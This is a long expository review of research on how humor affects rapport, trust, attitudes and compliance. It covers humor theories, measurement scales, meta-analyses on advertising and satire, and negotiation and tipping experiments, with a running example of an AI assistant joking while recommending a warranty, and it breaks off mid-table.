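# Humor as a Means of Rapport and Persuasion in Conversations Between People and AI

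## What are humor, rapport and persuasion, and how are they measured?

People joke to put each other at ease, and advertisers, salespeople and politicians joke to win customers and votes. Conversational agents are software or robots that talk with people, from scripted chatbots to large language models. They now joke too, sometimes in the same conversation where they give advice or recommend a product. Psychologists have long studied how jokes affect the people who hear them, but most of their evidence is about human speakers, advertisements, robots and scripted programs, and little of it is about current language models.

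Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to buy the extended warranty on a new washing machine. The assistant replies that it has never done a load of laundry, so at least it comes to the question with clean hands, and then recommends the three-year plan. The customer may smile, warm to the assistant, come to believe that the warranty is good value, and buy it. Each of these four outcomes (amusement, liking, agreement and action) can happen without the others. For example, a customer can laugh without buying the plan, or buy it because doing so is easy while still thinking it poor value. An experiment that records only smiles therefore can't show whether the joke changed customers' opinions of the warranty or led them to buy it.

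Researchers call the laundry line a humor appeal: a joke or other humorous element in a message that is meant to influence someone.

### Why things are funny

In the oldest account, the superiority theory, laughter expresses a feeling of being better than someone else or than one's former self. Thomas Hobbes called this feeling "sudden glory" in 1651. On this view, the customer laughs because the adviser turns out to be hopeless at laundry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes the objections, which began with Francis Hutcheson in the 18th century: people laugh at odd figures of speech without comparing themselves to anyone, and a gentleman in a coach who passes beggars feels better off but is not amused. A later experiment by Lambert Deckers also counts against the theory. He asked people to lift a series of weights that looked identical, and most of them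 laughed when one turned out to be much heavier or lighter than the rest.

According to the relief theory, laughter releases nervous energy. Sigmund Freud thought that a joke frees the energy people normally use to repress sexual and hostile feelings. If so, the most repressed people should laugh hardest at sexual and aggressive jokes, but Hans Eysenck found that people who express these feelings freely enjoy such jokes most. Few scholars now use relief as a general explanation of humor.

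Most philosophers and psychologists today hold some version of the incongruity theory, in which amusement comes from perceiving something that violates one's expectations. A comedian's set-up creates the expectation and the punch line violates it. In the laundry joke, "clean hands" first seems to mean innocence, then turns out to mean hands that have never touched a dirty sock. Some psychologists add that the pleasure comes from resolving the mismatch, as in solving a puzzle. The theory's known weakness is that violated expectations can just as easily frighten or disgust people.

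The benign violation theory is an attempt to repair this. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed that people are amused when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. They gave 66 people short stories in two versions. In one story, for instance, a son either snorts his dead father's ashes or buries them. On average, 44% said the versions with a violation made them laugh, compared with 5% for the ordinary versions. In a second experiment, a research assistant watched the faces of 73 readers without knowing which version each had. Of the readers who could see the behavior as both wrong and not wrong, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest. All five of their experiments used moral violations, so the extension of the theory to puns and wordplay is supported more by argument than by data.

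In one of those experiments, McGraw and Warren described a church that raffles off an SUV, which amused 92% of readers who never attended church and 62% of churchgoers. Because audiences differ in this way, researchers separate the presence of a joke from perceived humor, which is how funny the audience finds the message. They usually measure perceived humor with a rating scale. Careful experimenters also test their jokes beforehand, because otherwise a finding that humor had no effect may only mean that the jokes were bad. In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) had 20 people rate 100 Mandarin puns from 1 to 5 and dropped any that averaged below 3 for funniness or understandability. The remaining 90 averaged 3.69 for funniness.

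### Styles of joking

Theories of funniness explain little about what a joke does between two people. To study this, psychologists mostly use a scheme that Rod Martin and colleagues published in 2003, along with a 32-item questionnaire. The scheme classifies humor by whether people joke to improve their relationships or to lift themselves up, and by whether the joking is harmless or hurts someone. Affiliative humor is friendly joking that amuses others and eases relations. Self-enhancing humor is the habit of finding life's absurdities funny, even when alone or in low spirits. Aggressive humor uses sarcasm or ridicule to raise the speaker by putting others down.

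Martin calls the remaining style self-defeating humor, which means running oneself down too much in order to be accepted. Self-deprecating humor is broader and includes any joking at the speaker's own expense. Heintz and Ruch (2015), in *An examination of the convergence between the conceptualization and the measurement*, point out that the original scheme counts self-deprecation as affiliative so long as the speaker remains self-accepting. The laundry joke is therefore both self-deprecating and affiliative. It is unclear what harm to oneself would mean for software, but an AI's joke about its own ignorance could still reduce its source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy it seems.

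The questionnaire is less valid than its wide use suggests. Heintz and Ruch asked 340 German-speaking adults to answer it and to rate themselves against Martin's one-sentence definition of each style. The two measures shared 49% of their variance for self-defeating humor, about 18% for affiliative humor, 12% for aggressive humor and only 2% for self-enhancing humor. Some mismatch was likely because a single sentence is a crude measure, but 2% is very low. The questionnaire also covers a person's habits, but an experimenter who writes jokes for a chatbot has to classify the jokes themselves, and readers may see them differently.

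### Rapport, liking and trust

Rapport is a mutual sense of ease, attention and connection in a conversation, unlike liking, which one person can feel alone. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, gave the account that most later work builds on. They divided rapport into mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination, the sense of being in step. A conversation can have one of these without another. For example, people who eagerly compete to tell a newcomer a funny story are warm but badly coordinated. They also proposed that warmth matters more in first meetings and coordination matters more between people who know each other well. If that is right, a joke should help rapport most near the start of an acquaintance, though their argument was about people and did not consider chatbots.

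Experiments on rapport between people and machines measure either the person's own feeling of rapport or an onlooker's impression of the pair. On a strict reading, rapport would require the machine to feel something too, but Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal allowed that someone who only displays interest and warmth can produce a feeling of rapport in the other party. A common instrument is the Connection-Coordination Rapport scale. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), an experiment on robots that disclose things about themselves, participants rated 12 items on connection and 6 on coordination from 1 to 5. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) describes an eight-item version for outside observers who watch the interaction on video. Other scales divide rapport differently, so two studies that both report "rapport" may not have measured quite the same thing. For example, *Development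 and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience* (2025) reports work on dialogue agents that keeps attentiveness and coordination but replaces positivity with "face management", which is care for the other person's self-image.

Some questionnaires score liking and rapport separately. The one in *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) also scores interaction quality and social presence, which is roughly the sense that somebody is there.

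Trust is the readiness to rely on someone or something. Measurements of it also depend on how the questions are worded. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two standard questionnaires. In one, people judge the robot's performance by estimating what percentage of the time it was reliable, while in the other they report whether its movements made them feel uneasy. A joke might plausibly relax someone without changing their estimate of how often the machine is right, and a study that used only one of the questionnaires would not show both results.

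### Agreement, action and scrutiny

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, and persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. Experimenters usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate a proposal or product after the message, and sometimes also before it.

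Compliance is doing what someone asks or suggests, whether or not one's opinion has changed. The best measures record what people do, such as whether they give money, how much they give, or which option they pick. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) describes a measure in which people rank a set of items, hear a robot's suggestions, and may then change the ranking. Their score rises with each change toward the robot's suggestions and falls with each change against them. Many studies ask only what people intend to do, which is easier to collect but weaker evidence of behavior.

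Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking whether a message is true and its arguments are good. It is the hardest of these outcomes to observe. One method is thought listing, in which people write down after the message whatever went through their minds and then, as *Social representations and interface layout* describes, mark each thought as favorable, unfavorable or neutral. Unfavorable thoughts suggest counterarguing, or thinking of objections while the message comes in. The method depends on people's memory and honesty, and a short list may reflect boredom with the task.

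A more indirect method is to vary the quality of the arguments. If people are paying attention, strong arguments should persuade them much better than weak ones. If both persuade equally well, people weren't evaluating the arguments closely.

### Two routes to persuasion

This method is based on the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed to explain why the same feature of a message, such as an expert speaker, helped in some experiments, had no effect in others and backfired in a few. They use "elaboration" to mean careful thinking about the arguments. When people have the motivation and ability to think, they take the central route and judge the message on its merits. When either is missing, they take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most everyday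 listening falls between them.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) summarizes a 1984 experiment in which students read a case for raising tuition, either at their own university or at a distant one. Some read three strong arguments, some three weak ones, and some all six. Students whose own fees were at stake judged the arguments on their merits, while those with nothing at stake went by the number of arguments and found six more convincing than three. The model predicts that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer, resist later attack better and guide behavior more reliably.

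Amusement is a pleasant mood, and Petty lists several ways a mood can affect persuasion. People who are barely thinking may take feeling good as a sign that they like what they are being offered. Mood can also change how much people think, or bias the thinking of those who are paying attention so that good outcomes seem likelier. It can count as evidence, which is reasonable when the product is a comedy show but less so when it is a warranty. Finally, it can make people more confident in what they are already thinking. Petty reports that people who smiled during a message trusted their own thoughts more. This effect can weaken persuasion too, because a customer who has noticed a flaw in the warranty would become surer of it.

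This flexibility is also a weakness. Because the model allows a joke to raise persuasion, lower it or leave it unchanged, it can accommodate almost any result after the fact. It makes a real prediction only when the experimenter fixes in advance how hard people are thinking. Rival Bayesian accounts treat a speaker's reliability as evidence that people combine with the arguments however hard they think, and on that view trusting a good adviser is reasonable. Even within Petty and Cacioppo's model, the peripheral route is not the same as manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of giving reasons the person can weigh.

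### Do people treat computers as people?

Nearly all of this theory comes from research on human speakers. The main reason to think it applies to machines is the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis, which Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It holds that people apply social habits such as politeness and reciprocity to computers more or less automatically, even though they know a computer is not a person. If so, a machine should get some of the same benefits from joking that a person does.

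The hypothesis can mean that people respond to machines in the same way as to people, or that they respond just as strongly. An early study of humor cast doubt on the second, much bolder claim. Rao and colleagues describe this 1999 study by Morkes and others, in which people felt less sociable and less amused when they believed their partner was a computer rather than a person using one. In Rao and colleagues' own experiment, 57 people read the same puns, presented as coming from either an AI or a human. The two groups found the puns about equally funny, but their recorded brain activity differed. The researchers had prepared a fixed list of puns, so the experiment tested the effect of the label "AI", not a language model's ability to be funny.

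### Reading r and d

Two numbers recur in this research. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two things go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The standardized difference d compares two groups: it is the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). For two groups of equal size, one converts into the other like this:

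d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Pooled studies of humor and persuasion find an r of about .13, which converts to d = 2(.13)/√(1 − .13²), or about 0.26. If two groups of customers rated the warranty from 1 to 7, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, the group that got the pitch with the joke would average about 0.4 points higher than the group that got it without.

The two groups' ratings would still be very similar. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 90%. About 60% of the customers who heard the joke would give a rating above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the joke had no effect. If one customer were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the joke would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

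An r can also come from a survey or from ratings within a single group, but it is then harder to interpret. If customers who found the assistant funnier also liked it more, the joke may have made them like it, or they may have found it funnier because they already liked it. Only an experiment that randomly assigns customers to hear the joke or not can distinguish these two explanations.

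## Does humor make people like and trust each other more?

In several experiments, strangers randomly assigned to share something funny generally felt closer afterwards than those assigned to share something ordinary. The evidence on trust is more limited and comes mostly from negotiations. Everyone in these studies was dealing with another person, or thought they were, so the results apply to conversations with AI only by inference.

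### Strangers who share something funny

In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2004, Barbara Fraley and Arthur Aron paired strangers of the same sex, according to the blog post *Interpersonal Attraction and Sense of Humor* (2024). Some pairs did playful tasks, such as acting out a commercial in gibberish, while others did tasks that weren't funny. Wood, Chadha and colleagues report in *Laughter indicates perceived similarity among friends and strangers* that the playful pairs felt closer afterwards. Treger, Sprecher and Erber ran a similar experiment in 2013 with pairs of one man and one woman, and humor was again associated with more liking and closeness. This seemed to be because people had enjoyed themselves and thought their partner liked them.

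Nobody in the gibberish task was joking to win the other person over, so these experiments show how sharing a funny experience affects two people. They don't quite show whether telling a joke makes people like the teller more. Treger and colleagues came closer to testing that by reanalyzing an older experiment in which strangers told each other about themselves. People liked a partner more when the partner used more humor. But the experiment didn't assign humor at random, and people may well joke more with someone who already seems to like them.

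Laughing may also make people more open. Gray, Parkinson and Dunbar (2015), in *Laughter's Influence on the Intimacy of Self-Disclosure*, showed people a stand-up routine, a golf lesson or a pleasant nature film, then had them write something about themselves for another participant to read. They included the nature film to separate the effect of laughter from that of a good mood. Outside observers rated the messages as more intimate after laughter than in the control condition, but the writers' own ratings showed no such difference. Gray and colleagues suggest that laughter makes people reveal more about themselves without noticing. Alternatively, the observers may have been responding to a chattier style of writing, which the ratings alone can't rule out.

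Laughter can make people feel closer without making them more generous. In *Laughter influences social bonding but not prosocial generosity to friends and strangers*, Dunbar, Frangou and colleagues (2021) used a standard economic game in which one person decides how much money to give another. Laughter raised people's pain thresholds, which the researchers took as a sign of endorphin release, and seemed to strengthen their sense of bonding, but it did not reliably change how much they gave. The review *Laughter and its role in the evolution of human social bonding* describes one such experiment with 50 people, most of them strangers. They indicated how close they felt to the rest of their group by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. People felt closer after a comedy, but when the experimenters asked whether they would give part of their fee to the person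 on their left, those who had laughed gave no more than the others.

### Humor in negotiations

Humor may build trust even between negotiators, who have more reason than most people to be wary of a stranger's charm. Kurtzberg, Naquin and Belkin (2009) had 122 executive MBA students negotiate by e-mail. In some pairs, one person first sent the other a cartoon about negotiation. These pairs reported more trust and satisfaction and reached deals worth more to the two sides combined. A popular account, Bakadesuyo's *Can humor make you a better negotiator*, puts the increase in profits at 15%. The extra value came from discovering issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. This would fit with the cartoon making people more willing to talk openly, though the person who sent it also did better individually.

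In Kurtzberg and colleagues' second experiment, 216 MBA students bargained over a fixed sum. After a humorous start, first offers were more likely to fall within the range that both sides could accept, and the final split was more even. The joke seems to have made people more reasonable, and it didn't give the joker a larger share. The experiment was a classroom exercise, and the researchers warn against generalizing far from it.

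A joke can also benefit only the person who makes it. In *A little humor goes a long way*, Garnier, Hamstra and colleagues (2024) asked 589 people to imagine selling a wardrobe on an online marketplace and receiving a buyer's offer, either with or without a joke. Of the sellers who got the joke, 82% accepted the offer, compared with 62% of those who didn't. The sellers also found the joking buyer friendlier and no more impertinent. Garnier and colleagues warn that a funny buyer could talk sellers into a worse deal. However, these sellers had no real money at stake, and people selling a real wardrobe may hold out for longer.

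*Sticks and Stones* (Bitterly, Yip and Schweitzer, 2016) reports three experiments in which aggressive humor, such as insulting jokes, helped negotiators get a better deal, apparently because it made the two sides feel closer. Jokes that were too offensive hurt the joker's results instead.

### How a joke could build rapport

There are several plausible routes from a joke to rapport, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

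A joke makes two people pay attention to the same thing at once. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal count mutual attentiveness as one component of rapport, so shared attention may help explain how humor builds rapport. But strangers who do a dull task together also share their attention, and none of these experiments isolates its effect.

A joke can also be a sign of goodwill, since people seldom bother to amuse someone they dislike. The evidence for this explanation is better. Garnier and colleagues' analysis suggests that sellers accepted the joking buyer's offer because the buyer seemed friendly, and Treger and colleagues found that people who had shared humor felt more liked. But in both studies, the experimenters randomly assigned only the humor, not the feeling that followed it. Sellers who were already inclined to accept may have described the buyer more kindly.

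Jokes also reveal shared knowledge. A joke usually leaves something unsaid, and only listeners with the right background can fill it in. The laundry joke about "clean hands" is lost on anyone who doesn't know that the phrase can mean innocence. When both people laugh, each learns that the other understood. Kurtz and Algoe (2016), in *When Sharing a Laugh Means Sharing More*, tested a version of this idea. Their participants watched a video while apparently on a video call with another person of the same sex. As Dr Happy's *The 1 key to using laughter to strengthen your relationships* explains, the other person was a recording. The recorded person laughed equally often during a very funny video and a less funny one, but only smiled occasionally during an unfunny one. People felt more similar to a partner who laughed at the same things they did. The funnier video presumably also amused them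 more, so the design doesn't fully separate the effect of laughing together from the effect of laughing. Still, a recording was enough to create a feeling of similarity, at least when people believed it was a live person.

Finally, laughter shows the joker that the joke was welcome, so the conversation can stay playful. Kurtz and Algoe tested how a partner's laughter affects the person who hears it, but their participants hadn't told the jokes. The full loop, in which one person jokes, the other laughs and the first grows bolder, is plausible but mostly untested.

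### Does laughing cause liking, or liking cause laughing?

Friends laugh together more than strangers do. That could be because laughter made them friends, or because people laugh more easily with someone they already like.

Wood and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring feelings before and after a conversation. They recruited 66 students, who each brought a friend, and also paired everyone with a stranger. After a short icebreaker between the strangers, all the students rated how similar and close they felt to each partner. Each pair then spent just over three minutes on a video call discussing how they were alike and how they differed, and rated each other again. Pairs who felt more similar beforehand laughed together more. But when the researchers accounted for the earlier ratings, laughter did not predict how similar people felt at the end. Among friends, laughter was related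 to how similar they thought their expectations of the friendship were, not to how similar those expectations actually were.

This is good evidence that liking and similarity come before a lot of laughter, and weaker evidence that laughter has no effect on them. The ratings before and after were almost the same (r = .87), which left little change for laughter to explain. In 37% of the pairs, neither person laughed at all. Wood and colleagues observed laughter without manipulating it, and they say the study may have been too small to detect a subtle effect. The one sign of an effect was that strangers who laughed together for longer felt more strongly that they saw things the same way, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

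Studies over longer periods give some evidence that laughter comes before closeness. In research by Jolink and Algoe that Wood and colleagues describe, first-year students reported how much they had laughed with new acquaintances. The more two people laughed together at their first meeting, the more likely they were to meet again and to have a good relationship by the end of the semester. But the students may have laughed more with people who suited them from the start. Kashdan, Yarbro and colleagues had 162 people keep a two-week diary of their social lives, covering 5,510 face-to-face interactions. After an interaction with laughter, people reported more intimacy and enjoyment in the next one, but intimacy and enjoyment didn't reliably lead to laughter later. However, the effect appeared even when the next interaction was with somebody else, which looks more like a good mood carrying over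 than rapport between two people.

My reading of all this would be too neat if it named a single direction, because the evidence supports both.

The random-assignment experiments show that a funny experience can make strangers feel closer for a while, but Wood and colleagues show that people also laugh because they already feel close. Frequent laughter in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the jokes created the rapport.

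Laughter isn't a dependable sign of enjoyment. In PsyPost's *New psychology research indicates laughter can communicate a lot more* (2023), a laughter researcher reports that people who laughed more in conversations with strangers enjoyed the conversations less, although their partners felt they had more in common with them. Some of them were probably laughing to keep an awkward conversation going.

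### Shared jokes and jokes at a partner's expense

The kind of humor matters too, and the largest set of evidence on this comes from couples. Hall's *Humor in romantic relationships* (2017) combined 43 samples, totaling 15,177 participants. All six positive types of humor were associated with higher relationship satisfaction, and four of the five negative types with lower satisfaction. Satisfaction had a small association with people's ratings of their own humor, a medium one with their ratings of their partner's humor, and a large one with humor the couple shared. In the University of Kansas' *Relationship success tied not to joking but shared sense of humor* (2017), Hall says that being thought funny matters much less than "the humor that couples create together".

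Instrumental humor, or joking to achieve some purpose, was not associated with satisfaction. It is probably the type closest to a salesperson's joke, though smoothing over a quarrel with a partner is very different from trying to make a sale.

These are all correlations, and happy couples may find more to laugh about and remember more of it. In the samples where people filled in questionnaires about shared humor, its correlation with satisfaction ranged from .35 to .78. In the three where researchers watched couples talk, it was −.08, .23 and .36. Three samples are too few to be sure, but the gap suggests that some of the large association comes from contented people describing everything about their relationship favorably. The direction was more consistent for attacking humor, or joking at the partner's expense, which went with lower satisfaction in all 15 samples that measured it.

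### What a joke can cost the person who tells it

Most of this research concerns jokes that worked. *Risky Business* (Bitterly, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2017) also covers jokes that failed, in eight experiments on status, meaning how much respect and esteem others have for a person. In one, 160 people wrote testimonials for a pet-waste removal service and listened to two presenters who secretly worked for the experimenters. In half the sessions, the second presenter added the joke that the cleaners hadn't even been upset to learn that he had no pet. Audiences who heard the joke rated his status at 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.43 among those who didn't, and also thought him more competent. In another experiment, with 190 people, a pun on the Swiss flag being "a big plus" raised the points the audience gave the presenter as a possible group leader from 4.85 to 6.66 out of 25.

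To compare good and bad jokes directly, Bitterly and colleagues had 186 people read about a job interview. The manager asks what the candidate would do after winning the lottery. The candidate either mentions a vacation in Hawaii, makes a harmless joke about dying before revealing where the money is, or makes a crude remark about sex. The manager then laughs or sits in silence. Readers rated the candidate from 1 to 7:

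| Candidate's answer | Competence | Confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 3.95 | 4.29 | 4.07 |
| Harmless joke, manager laughs | 4.45 | 5.78 | 4.62 |
| Harmless joke, silence | 3.74 | 5.03 | 3.68 |
| Crude joke, manager laughs | 3.00 | 6.00 | 3.73 |
| Crude joke, silence | 2.34 | 5.30 | 2.97 |

Every joke made the candidate look more confident, but only the harmless joke that got a laugh made the candidate look more competent, raising the competence rating by half a point. The crude joke lowered the rating by 1.6 points when it met silence, and by less when the manager laughed.

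The effect of a harmless joke that falls flat is less clear. The drop in status in this experiment was too small to be statistically reliable, and an earlier interview experiment found no drop. But in a later interview experiment with 509 people, a harmless joke about CrossFit that was met with silence lowered the candidate's status from 3.94 to 3.27. Most of these participants read about a joke told to someone else, and they judged respect, which is different from liking.

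Bitterly and colleagues also measured mood in two of their experiments, and good mood didn't explain the gains in status. People seem to have treated a good joke as evidence of ability, since it takes some skill to judge what an audience will find funny and acceptable.

Humor can make people like and respect a speaker more but believe them less. Bitterly and Schweitzer (2019), in *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures*, studied people who have to reveal something unflattering, such as a job candidate explaining why they left their last job after a month. Across five studies, adding humor made the speaker seem warmer and more competent, but it also made listeners less inclined to think the unflattering information was true. The assistant's laundry joke also admits a real limitation in a funny way. If people respond to software as they did to these speakers, the customer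 would like the assistant more for the joke but take its admission of ignorance less seriously.

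## How much does humor change attitudes and actions?

On average, humor makes a message slightly more persuasive, and it affects what people learn more than what they plan to do. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many earlier ones. Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies from several fields. They found these average correlations between humor and each outcome, shown here with the equivalent d:

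| Outcome | r | d | Chance that a random person who got the humor scores higher than one who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | .23 | 0.47 | 63% |
| Attitudes | .12 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Intention to act | .09 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Persuasion overall | .13 | 0.26 | 57% |

If humor had no effect, the last column would read 50% throughout.

Small effects can still matter commercially. Suppose 10% of customers would buy the washing machine warranty after a plain pitch, and a joke raises everyone's inclination to buy by 0.18 standard deviations. If inclinations follow a bell curve and people buy once theirs passes a fixed point, between 13% and 14% would buy after the joke. A company that talks to a million customers would sell roughly 35,000 extra warranties, though the joke would change very few customers' decisions. This assumes that people act on their stated intentions.

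The average also covers very different kinds of jokes. Walter and colleagues found that humor related to the message worked better with people who care a lot about the subject. The assistant's line about never having done a load of laundry is about the assistant itself and has little to do with whether the warranty is worth buying. A joke about machines that wait for the guarantee to expire before they flood the kitchen would be related, because it contains the argument for extra cover, which someone seriously weighing the purchase can use.

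In the same meta-analysis, persuasion rose with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then fell. *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of a cartoon-based health campaign, advises being funny but not too funny. It also notes that Walter and colleagues found weaker effects in health than in other areas, perhaps because people think longer about health decisions than about what to buy.

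### Liking the ad, the brand and the advertiser

The standard meta-analysis of humor in advertising is a 2009 study by Martin Eisend, a marketing professor. According to Marketing Week's *Laughing all the way to the bank*, he found 54 papers published between 1960 and 2004 and kept the 38 whose data had no quality problems. Humorous ads got more attention and put people in a better mood. People also liked the ads and the brands more and were more inclined to buy. But the effect on attitudes to the ad was about twice as large as the effect on attitudes to the brand.

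Eisend found no evidence that humor made people like the advertiser. In the experiments on strangers, by contrast, sharing something funny usually brought people closer. Viewers may credit an ad's joke to an actor or an agency rather than to the company that paid for it. A chatbot tells its own jokes, so customers might well like the chatbot more, but they wouldn't necessarily like the company behind it more.

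Humor also reduced source credibility in Eisend's analysis, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the benefits. Marketing Week reports that the main benefits were significant at the 0.1% level and the loss of credibility only at the 5% level. Eisend examined 16 outcomes. If humor had affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would still be 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

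The loss of credibility fits Bitterly and Schweitzer's work on joking admissions, though a good joke also made presenters seem more competent. A witty speaker may seem competent without seeming to mean everything literally. Advisers need people to take their advice literally, so joking could hurt an adviser even if customers think the adviser is clever.

Researchers also disagree about how funny an ad should be. Eisend found that brand attitudes kept improving as ads got funnier, with no sign of the later decline that Walter and colleagues reported. This may be because the two analyses covered different material. A joke can crowd out more information in a message about vaccination or pensions than in a soft drink ad. But neither analysis tested this explanation directly.

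Newer work on advertising doesn't settle these questions. *Relationship Between Humor in Advertising and Attitude Towards Ads* (Kaur, 2022) combined studies of how much people like humorous ads. Their results differed widely, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular ad will do. *Explaining Variations in the Use of Humor in Advertising Across Countries* (Karpinska-Krakowiak, Eisend and colleagues, 2025) used studies from 15 countries over 90 years to examine how often ads use humor. Humor was more common in countries where romantic relationships are easier to dissolve, and Karpinska-Krakowiak and colleagues argue that it appeals to people looking for a partner. This could explain why advertisers use humor, but how often they use it isn't evidence that it increases sales.

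Results from real advertising campaigns are weak evidence that humor changes people's actions. Marketing Week describes an analysis by Les Binet and Peter Field of 243 campaigns from 2012 to 2020. The 118 humorous campaigns averaged 1.7 very large business effects, such as higher profits or market share, compared with 1.4 for the other 125. An advantage of this analysis over questionnaires is that it uses commercial results. However, the campaigns were not randomly assigned to use humor, and companies may choose humor when they already have a popular brand or an easy product to sell.

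### Compared with what?

Humor can look effective mainly because researchers compared it with a weak alternative. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) combined results from 22,969 participants. People learned more from satire than from messages that contained no relevant information, but they did not learn more from it than from regular news with similar content.

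The same problem could affect the correlation of .23 for knowledge. If some of the serious messages in those studies contained less information than the funny ones, part of the gain in knowledge would have come from the extra information.

Burgers and Brugman found only limited evidence that satire persuades people overall. It produced more positive feelings than regular news, but people were also more likely to discount its message as "only a joke". Satire was more persuasive on television than online or in print, and more persuasive among students than in the general population. Students are convenient to recruit for experiments, so humor may persuade people outside universities less than those experiments suggest.

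A smaller meta-analysis, *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), covered 33 studies with 7,469 participants and also found no overall persuasive advantage for political satire. But an average near zero can conceal real effects. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (2024) reports six experiments with 3,139 people in which humor affected attitudes through several routes that worked in opposite directions and largely canceled out. A speaker who kept the helpful effects and avoided having the message discounted could therefore be more persuasive than the average suggests.

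Satire may be better at damaging a person's reputation than at promoting a policy. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which 1,311 people watched either a satirical video or a directly critical one about the same target. The two groups found their videos equally critical, but those who saw the satire rated the target's reputation slightly lower. Burgers and Brugman found that satire was more persuasive when it targeted particular people or groups.

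### Higher prices and bigger tips

Very few experiments measure what people do after hearing a joke. The classic one is a 1981 study by Karen O'Quin and Joel Aronoff. *Practical Humor*, a chapter in a popular textbook on humor research, describes how its participants bargained over the price of a painting with a seller who secretly worked for the experimenters. In some negotiations, the seller named a final price and offered to throw in a pet frog. Buyers who heard the joke agreed to pay more than those who didn't.

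This is close to a real sale, because the seller wanted something from the buyer and the outcome was a price instead of a rating. The frog gave the buyer no reason to value the painting more highly. The result also agrees with Garnier and colleagues' wardrobe experiment, in which people accepted a joking buyer's offer more often. But amusement may not fully explain the effect. *Practical Humor* suggests that the joke implies the two sides are now close to agreement, which lets the buyer give way without losing face. If so, the same joke might have no effect at the start of a negotiation, or in a shop where prices are fixed.

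Tipping experiments involve real money in ordinary settings. Bell's *Can a Joke on a Card Increase Tips?* describes a 2002 experiment by Nicolas Guéguen in which customers at a bar received their coffee and bill with a joke card, an advertisement card, or no card. More customers left a tip when they got the joke. The advertisement made no significant difference, so the effect came from the joke rather than from being handed a card.

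*Waiter, there's a fly in my soup!* (Seiter and Weger, 2023) reports a field experiment in which restaurant servers tried several ways of pleasing customers. Joking and simply agreeing with customers' opinions both raised tips as a percentage of the bill, but compliments and exaggerated agreement didn't. Customers may have recognized heavy flattery as an attempt to earn a tip, but enjoyed jokes whatever the server's motive.

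A tip isn't quite compliance, since nobody in these experiments asked for one. Bell's explanation is that customers tip to return a small kindness. This could also explain why Dunbar and colleagues found that people who had laughed at a comedy were no more generous to each other. The other members of the group hadn't provided the comedy, so there was no kindness to return. If so, a joke makes people more generous to the person who tells it, but not to people in general. It's unclear whether anyone would feel obliged to return a chatbot's kindness.

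Humor can make an object more attractive even when nobody is telling a joke. In a 2009 experiment by Madelijn Strick and colleagues, also described in *Practical Humor*, people read an online magazine that showed products such as pens and energy drinks next to either bland drawings or funny cartoons unrelated to the products. Readers liked the products beside the cartoons more and said they would prefer them as a prize. There was no speaker to like and no argument to accept, so rapport can't explain the result. The simplest explanation is that readers transferred their pleasant feelings about the cartoons to the products.

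### When a joke makes a danger seem smaller

A joke can weaken a warning by making the problem seem less serious, an effect known as trivialization. According to benign violation theory, people are amused only by things that seem harmless, so an ad that makes them laugh at a danger would also make the danger seem a little more harmless.

Schiro (2016), in *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices*, tested humor in four studies of social advertising, which tries to change behavior for people's own good or the good of others. Some of the ads warned against texting while driving. Humor made the messages seem less serious, even when people didn't find the ads funny. But people liked the funnier ads more, and the more they liked an ad, the more persuasive they found it, so a very funny ad could make up for seeming less serious. Schiro concludes that humor may be worthwhile in these campaigns because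 more people will see and share the ads, not because it persuades each viewer better.

Attempting a joke was enough to trivialize the subject, but the compensating benefit came only if the joke was good. The evidence for the benefit is also weaker, because it rests on correlations between how funny people found an ad, how much they liked it and how persuasive it was.

An experiment with health posters in Japan found that the subject matters a great deal. Suka and Shimazaki (2023), in *Effectiveness of using humor appeal in health promotion materials*, showed each participant one poster, with about 200 people per poster. In their first survey, each subject had a plain poster and two with humorous drawings, one showing what people lose by not acting and the other what they gain by acting. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how persuasive the poster was and how much resistance they felt to it. The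 table shows persuasiveness minus resistance:

| Subject | Plain poster | Humorous drawing of the loss | Humorous drawing of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning end-of-life care | −0.31 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cancer screening | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Bone marrow donation | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.12 |

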